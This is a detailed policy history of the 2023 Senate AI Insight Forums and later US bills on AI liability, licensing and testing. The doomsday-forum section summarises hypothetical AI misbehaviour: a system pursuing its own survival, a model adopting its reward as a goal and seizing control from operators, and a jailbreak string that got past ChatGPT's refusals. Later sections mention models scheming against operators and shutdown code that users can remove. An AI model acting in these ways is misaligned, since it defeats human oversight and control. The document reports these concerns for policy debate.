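The sixth forum covered privacy for an hour and then liability for an hour, with most of the second hour on Section 230. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, thought, as Marcus had in May, that the section's protection did not fit chatbots, but that the law would stay ambiguous until Congress acted. Arnold pointed senators to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation wanted Congress to amend the law to cover chatbots. He compared a chatbot to a search engine, which also responds to users with material from elsewhere, and his organisation feared that liability would discourage innovation.

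Senators were interested in who should pay for harm caused by AI, and under what legal standard. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a chain in which one company supplies the training data, a second builds the model and a third turns it into a product. He said most guests agreed that whoever was best placed to take reasonable steps against the harm should be liable.

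For a model that can help someone make a weapon, that would often be the developer, who can test the model before releasing it. The principle works less well once strangers have downloaded and altered the model. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, which supports open-source software, was surprised that guests did not attack open models as a security threat. He accepted that AI might pose security risks in future, but called their connection with open source a "red herring". Amodei and Bengio had told senators the opposite in July, and neither was a guest at this forum.

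Tech Policy Press names 11 senators, besides the hosts, who attended at least part of that day's two forums. Ten were Democrats and one was an independent who caucused with them. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal, the main advocates of suing AI companies, is on the list.

### How far industry dominated

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated that the people at the first forum had a combined wealth of $550 billion. About 60 percent of the guests came from well-known technology companies. Over the first six forums, Tech Policy Press counted 108 guests, of whom 44, or 41 percent, came from industry. Nearly 40 came from civil society, including unions and think tanks, and 14 from universities. Without the first forum, industry's share falls to roughly 36 percent.

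These figures do not support the charge that companies filled most of the seats. But far fewer senators came to the later sessions, as the table shows.

| Forum | Guests | Senators reported at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September, overview | 22 | More than 60 |
| 24 October, innovation | 21 | About 20 |
| 1 November, workforce | 15 | Mostly staff attended |
| 1 November, high-impact uses | 16 | About 14 |
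| 8 November, elections and privacy | 34 in two sessions | 11, plus hosts |
| 29 November, transparency and copyright | 19 | 5, plus hosts |

The companies therefore had their largest share of the seats at the first forum, the only one that most senators watched, although Schumer could fairly say that he had invited a balanced group over the whole series.

The hosts had also planned for a strong business presence. The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, wrote in their May 2024 roadmap that they had wanted three kinds of guest at each forum: companies that build or use AI, suppliers of hardware and software, and a third group combining universities and civil society.

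Companies could also reach senators through lobbyists. More than 3,400 lobbyists worked on AI in 2023, twice as many as the year before, and corporations or their trade groups hired the vast majority, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate influence, but Gizmodo's *The AI Industry Has a Not So Secret Weapon* also reports a sharp increase in AI lobbying, of 185 percent, based on disclosures to the nonprofit OpenSecrets. The tax-software company Intuit had 64 lobbyists working on AI, more than Microsoft with 60 or Amazon with 35.

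Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* cites a larger figure from OpenSecrets, $957 million, but that covers lobbying on every issue that year, from taxes to trade, by groups that lobbied on AI. Those groups did not all want the same thing, since Microsoft supported licences for advanced models and IBM opposed them.

The guests' points of agreement are better evidence of influence than the number of guests. The two unanimous votes were for a role that nobody defined and for public money that many of the guests' organisations might receive. A former Google executive had proposed the amount. But universities wanted research money too, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that people from business had argued "forcefully" for regulation on 24 October. Any group that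 large and divided would probably have found it easier to agree on spending than on whom to restrict.

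## The forums of 6 December 2023 on doomsday scenarios and national security

Schumer held the last two forums on the same Wednesday. That morning, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, he told the Senate that the first would cover "doomsday scenarios" and the second national security. Seventeen guests came to the first, including Bengio and Russell, senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, a union official, investors, and several people who thought the danger was exaggerated. According to Tech Policy Press, the only senators besides the four hosts to attend any part of that forum were Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

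As with the earlier forums, there is no public transcript. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists written statements from 15 of the 17 guests. The guests wrote them beforehand, so they show what each one wanted senators to know, but not how anyone answered questions. The public accounts include almost nothing about what Rounds and Heinrich asked.

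### Schumer's questions

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement, Eighth AI Insight Forum*, set aside the first hour for long-term risks and the second for solutions. He and Young would lead the first hour, and Rounds and Heinrich the second. He said that the goal was "not to cause panic" but to consider what guardrails, if any, the country needed. His questions included:

- Could AI make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass the smartest humans?
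- What were the pros and cons of publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone run and alter it?
- How would advanced systems interact with one another as people supervised them less?
- How many more breakthroughs stood between large language models and superintelligence?
- If the United States prevented or slowed the development of AGI, would other countries do the same?

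In June Schumer had told people who wanted to stop AI that humanity had never turned back from an innovation. By December he was at least willing to discuss a slowdown. He also asked his guests to find new metaphors, because he found the comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power clumsy. The guests had already used many such comparisons in their written statements.

He then asked each guest to state, in 30 seconds or less, a "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI will be disastrous for humanity, and a "p(hope)". One participant told Axios (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023) that the exercise was "kind of surreal", and that the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one.

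Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, put the risk in double digits. He told Tech Policy Press that he would find the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent) equally unacceptable. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave no number and considered the risk on a par with other hypothetical, unproven ones. Russell refused to answer the question because people were "not just trying to predict the weather" but deciding what would happen.

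Russell's objection is a good one for legislators, because the chance of a disaster depends partly on the laws they pass. Schumer also does not seem to have set a time limit or defined doom in his question, so two guests with the same views could have given different numbers.

Russell said that several guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, made the opposite accusation in writing. He said that large companies spread fear to obtain rules that would shut out competitors, and that nonprofits invented "phantoms" to raise money to fight them. Some guests said the group had quickly dismissed the theory that companies were trying to shut out competitors, but at least two of those present had submitted statements defending it.

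### Why control might fail

In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) used chess to show that when researchers automate a mental task, the machine usually overtakes the best humans and stays ahead. Bourgon expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power. Humans have driven many other species to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with those species' needs, and Bourgon warned that a machine smarter than people might treat humans the same way.

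Bourgon thought that to prevent this, developers would have to give the machine goals that suited humanity, and that they could not do so without understanding how it worked. But he said they "grow" their models more than they build them, and find only trillions of numbers when they look inside. MIRI thought a solution might take several generations of research. Bourgon wrote that human extinction was the most likely outcome if companies built smarter-than-human AI before then.

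The argument has a gap. Not knowing a machine's goals is a good reason to distrust it, but does not show that its goals would probably be lethal. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, tried to fill this gap with three ways in which a system could acquire dangerous goals:

- Somebody might deliberately tell it to put its own survival first. Bengio thought that acting towards such an end should be a crime.
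- Developers cannot reliably build in limits. Researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer questions it was supposed to refuse.
- Developers train models by rewarding good behaviour. A capable system might adopt the reward itself as its goal, and take control from its operators to keep the rewards coming.

Bengio also described a slower route to catastrophe, in which companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals were doing so, and check fewer and fewer of them. He admitted that nobody could be fully confident about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory. But he said all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as a distinct possibility.

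He wanted a regulator to have its own off switch, because the developer of a dangerous system might have wanted the behaviour or might be profiting too much to stop it. This was his reply to people who said the developer could simply unplug the system.

### Permission before training

In July Bengio and Russell had asked for regulation that put the burden of proof on developers. Bengio now wanted a company to demonstrate safety before fully training a potentially catastrophic system, as well as before releasing it. This rule would cover training, unlike the licence to deploy that Brad Smith of Microsoft had supported in September, but a company would have to provide evidence about a system it had not finished making.

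Bengio suggested that regulators use the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough guide to whether it might be dangerous. President Biden had taken this approach in an executive order on 30 October, which required developers to report very large training runs but did not restrict them. Bengio also wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could become open source.

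Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, asked for proof that a system would not cross certain "red lines". The system must not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He called these conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety. He also wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and contain code that let the regulator shut it down. This seems unlikely to work, because Russell also wrote that people can very easily remove the safeguards from open models, and they could presumably remove the shutdown code too. His July proposal for hardware that cannot run unsafe programs was a better answer.

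Bourgon wanted a new federal office that could license the most advanced AI development. Until it existed, companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report to the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, which could halt development in a national emergency. He also asked Congress to clarify who was liable for harm, set up a registry of advanced chips and pay for better enforcement of export controls.

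Bourgon's larger aim was a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. In answer to Schumer's question about other countries, he said that export controls would deny them the chips they needed to build it. Senators in September had mostly wanted such controls to help America win the AI race, but Bourgon wanted to use them to help stop it. He proposed keeping the most advanced chips in a few monitored data centres, with no exceptions for any government or military.

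Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against such restraint in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). He thought licences would help big companies push start-ups aside and could hand leadership to China. Bourgon's coalition would meet the objection about China only if China joined or the chip controls worked, and Bourgon himself called the task "a tall order".

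Casado also wrote, wrongly, that recent advances had "solved" the problem of models being black boxes. Anthropic was trying to work out what happens inside its models, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan called this "a very difficult problem" in his statement for the forum.

### What the AI companies offered

Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, was concerned because the computing used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and more computing made models predictably better. Training still cost far less than the Hubble telescope, so there was plenty of room for growth. He thought systems nearly as intelligent as their designers might be hard to control, and that rapid progress would disrupt employment and the balance of power between countries. He also wrote that the systems of 2023 were not an imminent concern, and that making AI safe might turn out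 to be easy.

Anthropic's main response was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September. The policy sorts models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models need tighter security and stronger evidence of safety, and the company must pause training if it cannot meet the next level's requirements. Kaplan hoped that if the other leading laboratories adopted the policy as a standard, competition would push them all to solve safety problems, in a "race to the top". He also thought such policies could be a prototype for regulation.

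*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) described a similar framework that OpenAI was still writing. Mądry led the team that would test OpenAI's models for four dangers: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. He wanted measurements to replace hypothetical scenarios.

Neither man asked Congress for a law. Altman had asked for licensing in May and Amodei for mandatory tests in July, and their companies may have thought that those requests still stood. But the December statements described what the companies planned to do voluntarily, with very little about what they should be required to do.

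In reply to this approach, Bourgon wrote that rising valuations gave AI companies a "nigh-insurmountable financial incentive" to keep building even when the risks were severe. If Anthropic paused and a competitor did not, Anthropic would lose customers. Only a rule that bound both companies could prevent this.

### One in ten million

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) wrote of extinction, "I just don't get it". He thought people overestimate the chance of unlikely disasters they can picture vividly. He suggested dividing a disaster into steps, estimating the chance of each and multiplying the results. The table shows his 100-year example beside a calculation with less optimistic numbers, chosen only for comparison.

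| Step | Ng's estimate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

At Ng's rate, humanity could expect this disaster about once in a billion years. Bourgon's double-digit figure was at least a million times higher than Ng's, though it had no stated time limit.

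Each probability after the first has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. This makes the second step more likely than it looks. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that turns one system against people may also affect the others that are supposed to stop it. Ng called the estimate hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable, but his method still helps senators see which step the experts disagree about.

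Ng based his first number partly on how well existing models behaved. He described one test in a letter the following week, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He gave GPT-4 a pretend command that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans were the main cause. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the command and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. Bourgon had also written that present systems posed no threat to humanity's existence, so the two men disagreed about future systems, which nobody could yet test.

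Ng objected to rules based on computing power by comparing AI to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device, so he argued that the government should regulate the device. Bengio replied that regulators often have to act before anyone knows what a model can do, and computing power is one of the few things they can measure in advance. The comparison also fails for the danger that worried Bengio most, an AI pursuing a goal of its own, because a motor cannot do that.

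Ng wanted some legislation. He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department and other agencies to study possible disasters and estimate how likely they are. He also wanted services with many users to share more information with researchers and journalists, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than one with 100.

Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider did not do so, and she thought it would have been wrong to halt physics research over that possibility. She objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which she said used religion to polarise the debate.

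However, physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe before they switched it on. One was that cosmic rays regularly hit the Earth with more energy. Bengio pointed out that AI developers understand their own products less well than almost any other engineers understand theirs.

Omaar accepted that policymakers could not tell which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to notify if somebody built it. Companies could take part voluntarily. If Bourgon was right that people would probably lose control soon after such systems became possible, the institute's warning would come too late.

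### Evidence on biological weapons

Two biologists at the forum disagreed about how much evidence senators already had. Alexander Titus, of the University of Southern California, wanted to know how much AI added to the danger that existed without it (*Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, 2023). He said that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet compared the information an attacker can get from models with what is available on the internet. He also warned of another doomsday scenario, in which fear restricts the use of AI in biology and people die because new medicines arrive late or never.

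In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, Casagrande (2023) described an experiment that his company, Gryphon Scientific, had helped the RAND Corporation run. Teams planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and others with only the internet. The teams with the model planned the operational side significantly better but did no better on the science. Few teams took part, and Casagrande wrote that nobody had yet done a large enough study.

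Gryphon had also tested simulated versions of older models, which answered its questions significantly worse than the newest ones. He concluded that the next generation would make fewer of the mistakes that still limited the models' usefulness to an attacker. His results were the best experimental evidence of catastrophic danger in these statements, though they concerned people misusing AI, not machines escaping control.

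In his letter, Ng called a deliberate biological attack the main doomsday risk that deserved more study. But he argued that if AI speeds up a step that takes 10 percent of the work, 90 percent still remains. This argument holds only for an attacker who could complete that step without help. If an attacker lacks the knowledge to complete it, supplying that knowledge matters far more than saving time. Ng partly accepted this and suggested keeping hard-to-find dangerous knowledge out of training data.

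### Whether extinction was a distraction

Janet Haven directed Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on society. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023), she argued that claims about a future superintelligence cannot be proved or disproved, and should not distract Congress from people whom AI was already harming. Her examples included racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about welfare benefits and civil rights abuses by police. She wrote that politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had known what the bomb did to people, but that there was no comparable evidence about AI.

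Bengio gave the best reply in his statement. He agreed that society often does well by responding to a technology's dangers after they appear, but thought AI could do too much damage for that approach. Russell added that it was better to prepare too early than too late. He also addressed a common confusion, seen in Haven's phrase "sentient superintelligence", by saying that consciousness was irrelevant. A chess program, for example, can beat a human player just by being good at chess.

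Haven thought that laws against present harms would also help with future ones. She asked Congress to require testing before release, reports on how systems affect people, and human involvement in decisions. Under her proposal, organisations would not use systems that proved unsafe or violated people's rights. She called the option of not using such systems an "irreplaceable policy lever" for anyone worried about extinction. Tests can also make some unprovable claims provable. Haven cited research on whether AI could help to make poisons.

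The two kinds of rule overlap only partly. A hospital's decision not to use an AI system does nothing about a model that escapes from a laboratory during training, and a licence based on computing power would not cover a small program that rejects job applicants because of their race. Congress would have to write both kinds, though one agency could enforce them.

Like Haven, Ng and Casado complained that talk of extinction was a distraction, but they disagreed with her about what Congress should do instead. Haven wanted democratic control over AI's purposes, even if it harmed companies' interests. Casado worried mainly about regulations that would hold back innovation.

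There is little evidence that doomsday scenarios crowded out other subjects. Schumer gave them two hours across the nine forums, and only two senators besides the hosts came. The forums also made time for jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, and senators had asked mostly about such matters in May and July. Nobody at the doomsday forum seems to have argued for ignoring present harms. Bourgon told the Washington Examiner, in *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, that the guests generally acknowledged these harms. Okezue Bell of the nonprofit Fidutam said that some guests thought dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would keep those problems from growing into larger disasters.

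### What the hosts concluded

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Eighth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. First, AI could do great good and great harm. Second, competition among open-source developers could make AI safer if the leading companies took a more open approach. Third, government had to create and enforce guardrails to keep unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom. Fourth, research on alignment (making AI do what people intend) was essential to reducing existential risk and needed federal help.

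It is surprising that Schumer described the second point as agreed. Bengio had written that publishing the most capable models "could lead to catastrophic outcomes", and Russell had written that open models dramatically increased all the risks he listed. Unless both changed their minds that morning, Schumer overstated the agreement. He also left out the powers they had requested, such as the power to refuse permission to train a model. But he did accept one of Bengio's main requests, for alignment research, and gave extinction as the reason.

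Schumer told reporters, without naming anyone, that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected. His description fits Kaplan and Mądry, who wrote calmly about future risks, but not Russell, who called further progress towards AGI without better safety "an unacceptable risk", or Bourgon, who expected extinction.

Young refused to divide the risks into doomsday and everything else, telling the Washington Examiner that there were "many gradations in between" and that he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. Ng and Titus had asked for something similar. The request is sensible, but Congress would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and what to do while researchers developed the method.

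Casado later interviewed Young at an event held by his firm, known as a16z, which published the conversation. Casado recalled that Young had asked for his p(doom) at the forum, and asked for Young's in return. "Low, but not non-existent," Young said. He thought a couple of the doomsday scenarios might be real and that the country should hedge against them, studying them before taking more costly action. He also credited the forums with helping to "keep certain colleagues honest" who might otherwise have regulated aggressively.

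Rounds said the hosts were considering "five or six" bills, but he did not name the bills because he wanted committees to feel that the ideas were their own. The four senators' roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Senate AI Working Group, 2024), lists the morning's meeting as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", without the word "doomsday".

### The afternoon on national security

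The second forum had 21 guests, most of them from technology companies, defence companies or the national security establishment. They included Alex Karp of Palantir, Eric Schmidt, and the heads of Anduril, Shield AI and Scale AI, which sell technology to the military. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and the retired general Jack Shanahan also came. Two guests represented civil liberties groups and one represented a union. Besides the hosts, five senators attended at least part of it: Bill Cassidy, Maggie Hassan, John Hickenlooper, Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey.

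In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks, Ninth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) asked how the Pentagon and intelligence agencies could obtain the most advanced AI and how the government could encourage start-ups to build it. He mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in a speech of about 450 words. He put his first questions to Schmidt, who, like most of the industry guests, called for more government money.

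Karp told Axios that AI should receive one percent of the Pentagon's budget, or roughly $8 billion a year. Other companies wanted the Pentagon to become a better customer and to make "big bets" on AI. Guests also asked for faster security clearances and new ways to recruit technical staff. In Vannevar Labs' *Scott Philips Statement to U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Philips asked whether America's military exercises and other activities in the Pacific were achieving their aims.

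Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical workers, objected to spending billions on "something that we're not even sure about" without strict oversight. He also wanted humans involved in every decision about national security. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice complained that the government's AI safeguards contained broad exemptions for the military and intelligence agencies. Flournoy told Tech Policy Press that nobody wanted to adopt AI carelessly, and that the guests had discussed how to adopt it responsibly and quickly. Other guests, however, said there was little discussion of the dangers of buying more military AI.

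Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks, Ninth AI Insight Forum*, again announced a consensus that America's lead in AI strengthened its security, that keeping that lead required robust investment in defence AI, and that any such effort had to account for competition with China. At the press conference afterwards, according to FedScoop's *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge*, Rounds praised the Energy Department's laboratories for the work they could do on defence. Young wanted diplomats to align AI regulations with those of allied countries.

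In his two prepared speeches that afternoon, the danger Schumer named was that adversaries might get ahead. He did not mention loss of control in either. China had come up in the morning, when he asked whether other countries would also slow down. Rounds told reporters that European rules would "chase AI development to the United States", and that he did not want American rules to chase it to adversaries.

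Two arguments from the morning session also applied to the session on national security. Bengio had warned that governments might gradually give up control by relying on AI to keep pace with their adversaries, and that a race could create the danger they feared. Bourgon had asked for chips to be monitored, with no exemption for any military. A few hours later, defence companies urged the same four senators to buy more AI, and no public account suggests that anyone raised either man's argument.

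## What became of licensing, liability and the China argument, December 2023 to December 2026

On 13 December 2023, a week after the forum on doomsday scenarios, Josh Hawley asked the Senate to pass his and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote, but a single objection stops it, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) explained. The Senate does most of its routine business this way because an ordinary bill can take days of floor time. Party leaders normally ask every office beforehand whether anyone will object, which senators call hotlining a bill.

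Opponents knew the request was coming, and the think tank TechFreedom organised a letter to Senate leaders warning that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. According to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to the American Civil Liberties Union.

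On the Senate floor, Hawley described a Microsoft chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife, and another that had encouraged a man to kill himself, which he did. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, which is hostile to the bill but quotes both senators at length, objected that the journalist had first prodded the chatbot for a long time. Hawley compared AI companies to Johnson & Johnson, saying that people had sued it over asbestos in its baby powder and the asbestos had then disappeared. According to the Congressional Record (2023), he told the Senate that a parent whose child got suicide advice from a chatbot could do nothing in court.

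This overstated the law, since nobody yet knew whether Section 230 covered chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the company Character.AI over her son's suicide, even though Congress had not changed the law. The company had argued mainly that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Hawley's bill would have removed one possible defence against such suits but left others.

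### Cruz objects

Ted Cruz said he shared Hawley's anger at big technology companies, but he objected that the Commerce Committee, where he was the senior Republican, had neither heard testimony on the bill nor debated it. He also raised competition with China. Investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, he said, over 14 times as much as into Chinese ones, and he wanted to keep that gap.

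The figures give Cruz's argument little support, because a lead that large suggests American companies could have afforded some lawsuits. Cruz also said that China paid for AI through government funds, which a comparison of start-up investment may largely miss.

Cruz objected at the end of his remarks, and the bill failed. Hawley then reminded Cruz that he had once suggested, at a Judiciary hearing, that letting people go to court might work better than a thousand regulations. Cruz replied that he was still open to this for social media, in a "focused and targeted way", but that "unleashing trial lawyers" on every AI company would be imprudent. The two men argued about children, censorship and competition. Hawley's office announced the defeat the same day in *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), which named Cruz as the objector.

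Hawley kept making the argument in 2024, as his office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed* shows. But unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so this one lapsed in January 2025, as did the bills to create Bennet and Welch's commission and Graham and Warren's licensing office.

### Two plans in the spring of 2024

The most precise licensing proposal came from four senators who had played little part in the hearings with Altman and Amodei. On 16 April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, sent the forum hosts a *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks* with Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine. The framework covered only the dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks.

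Their rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a one followed by 26 zeros, if the models were either general-purpose or meant for a risky field such as bioengineering. Control would come in three stages:

- Companies selling or renting out large amounts of computing power would report big customers.
- Developers would notify the government before training such a model, and protect it against theft.
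- Before release, the developer would need a licence, which would depend only on safeguards against the four dangers.

The proposal specified which models a licence covered and what the regulator should test for, both of which Hawley and Blumenthal had left open in 2023. It would have missed the case Brad Smith had imagined, of an academic with a cheap model that could help create a virus, because such a model would have fallen far below the threshold. All four dangers involved people misusing AI, so the proposal would have addressed a model that escaped its developers' control only if it led to one of those attacks. The senators also left Congress to choose the regulator.

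In December 2024 the four and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the plan into a bill that would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, evidently expecting colleagues to accept safety reviews more readily if they were presented as part of a contest with other countries. Romney retired a few weeks later and the bill expired.

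The forum hosts published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. The forums had left unclear whether that figure was annual. The hosts were much less definite about long-term risk. They noted that experts disagreed about what AGI was, and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then design a policy. They also asked committees to work out when testing before release should be compulsory. In the meantime, they encouraged companies not to release systems that failed the industry's own standards.

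The hosts suggested that committees consider whether existing liability law needed clarifying. They did not recommend a licence, a new regulator or a private right of action. Schumer had wanted the forums to speed up work on these questions, but after nine forums the hosts were handing them back to the committees. An estimate of AGI's dangers would have been useful, but a committee was unlikely to settle on one soon. Schumer had asked 17 experts for an estimate in December, and their answers ranged from zero to double digits.

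The Commerce Committee approved several AI bills that July, including John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's bill on transparency and certification, but none became law.

### "Disastrous"

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee, and on 8 May he held a hearing called *Winning the AI Race*. The witnesses included Altman and Smith, who had both supported licensing in 2023.

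Cruz asked how much it would harm America's chances to copy Europe and create a heavy-handed "prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Licensing is a form of prior approval, and two years earlier Altman had proposed to a different committee "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" and a new agency to issue and withdraw the licences.

The two answers do not flatly contradict each other. In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for models above a high threshold, while Cruz asked about AI in general and used the word "heavy-handed" in his question. The question was also misleading about Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of large language models to assess risks and keep records, but does not generally require them to get a government's permission first. Altman could have drawn these distinctions and restated his old proposal, but he instead told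 Brian Schatz of Hawaii that some policy was good and that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

In May 2023 Altman had listed Chinese progress first among the dangers of a regulator, but he had still wanted one. By 2025 models were much more capable, and therefore much closer to the threshold at which OpenAI itself would have needed a licence. That might explain his change of mind just as well as any new evidence about China would. He was also now answering Cruz, who invited him to condemn a regulator, rather than Graham and Kennedy, who had invited him to design one.

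### The ban on state laws

Since Congress had passed no general law on AI, states were writing their own. In the spring of 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years by adding a clause to a large tax and spending bill. Cruz rewrote the clause for the Senate as a condition on federal money for broadband. Supporters said that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology moving so fast, and asked for a federal transparency rule instead.

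Marsha Blackburn decided the outcome of the proposed ban on state AI laws. Her state, Tennessee, had a new law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, a subject she had raised with Altman in 2023. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz that made some exceptions for such laws and for child safety, then withdrew from the deal and moved to strike the ban altogether. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote to keep it.

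The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban was lost once Blackburn abandoned the deal, and Cruz himself voted to strike it. Still, this was the clearest floor vote on AI regulation in the three years after the forums, and the China argument failed to win it. Blackburn turned against the ban out of concern for artists and children, without any argument about catastrophe. Striking it also preserved the states' power to regulate the most dangerous models, which California used that September to make large developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes.

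In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Senator Schatz led six senators in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to repeal the order, according to his office.

### Testing without a pass mark

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, set up a testing programme within 90 days. The threshold is again 10^26 calculations in training, though the energy secretary could propose a new one. Developers of models above it would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, including code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

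The sponsors listed what the department should look for, including a model scheming against its operators and what they called loss-of-control scenarios. They also asked it to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalizing it. Hawley co-wrote the bill, which defined these dangers, though in 2023 he had let others raise them and had asked about Google, chips and jobs.

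Even so, the bill would not create a licensing system. Developers would have to take part in the tests, but the bill does not set the result a model needs before release. The 2023 framework had the same weakness. The sponsors evidently meant the programme as a first stage, because the energy secretary would have about a year to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The government would acquire its own evidence, which Altman's answers to Kennedy in 2023 had shown it badly needed, but the first dangerous model might arrive before the permanent system.

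### AI as a product

Two weeks earlier Hawley had chaired a hearing with parents whose children had killed or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In 2023 only victims of social media could give such testimony. On the same day as the testing bill, he and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which deals with such injuries.

The bill would declare AI systems to be products and create a federal claim for anyone harmed by a defective one. A plaintiff could win by showing that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, such as a chatbot that ends a conversation about suicide and gives a helpline number. A plaintiff could also win by showing that the developer failed to give an adequate warning, broke an explicit promise about the product, or sold it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A business that uses someone else's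 model could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the model. Companies could not use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could pass stricter laws.

Injured people could sue individually or as a class, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. This went much further than Hawley's bill of June 2023, which removed a defence without creating a claim. It was close to the private right of action he had proposed to Altman.

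If a customer used a start-up's model to kill 300 people, the victims' families would at least know which court to go to and what to prove. They would need an expert to testify that a safer design existed, and would still have to persuade the court that the company was responsible for the customer's crime. If they won, the company would probably be bankrupt. The bill doesn't require developers to buy insurance, so the problem Shavell described in 1986 remains for very large disasters.

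### Chips

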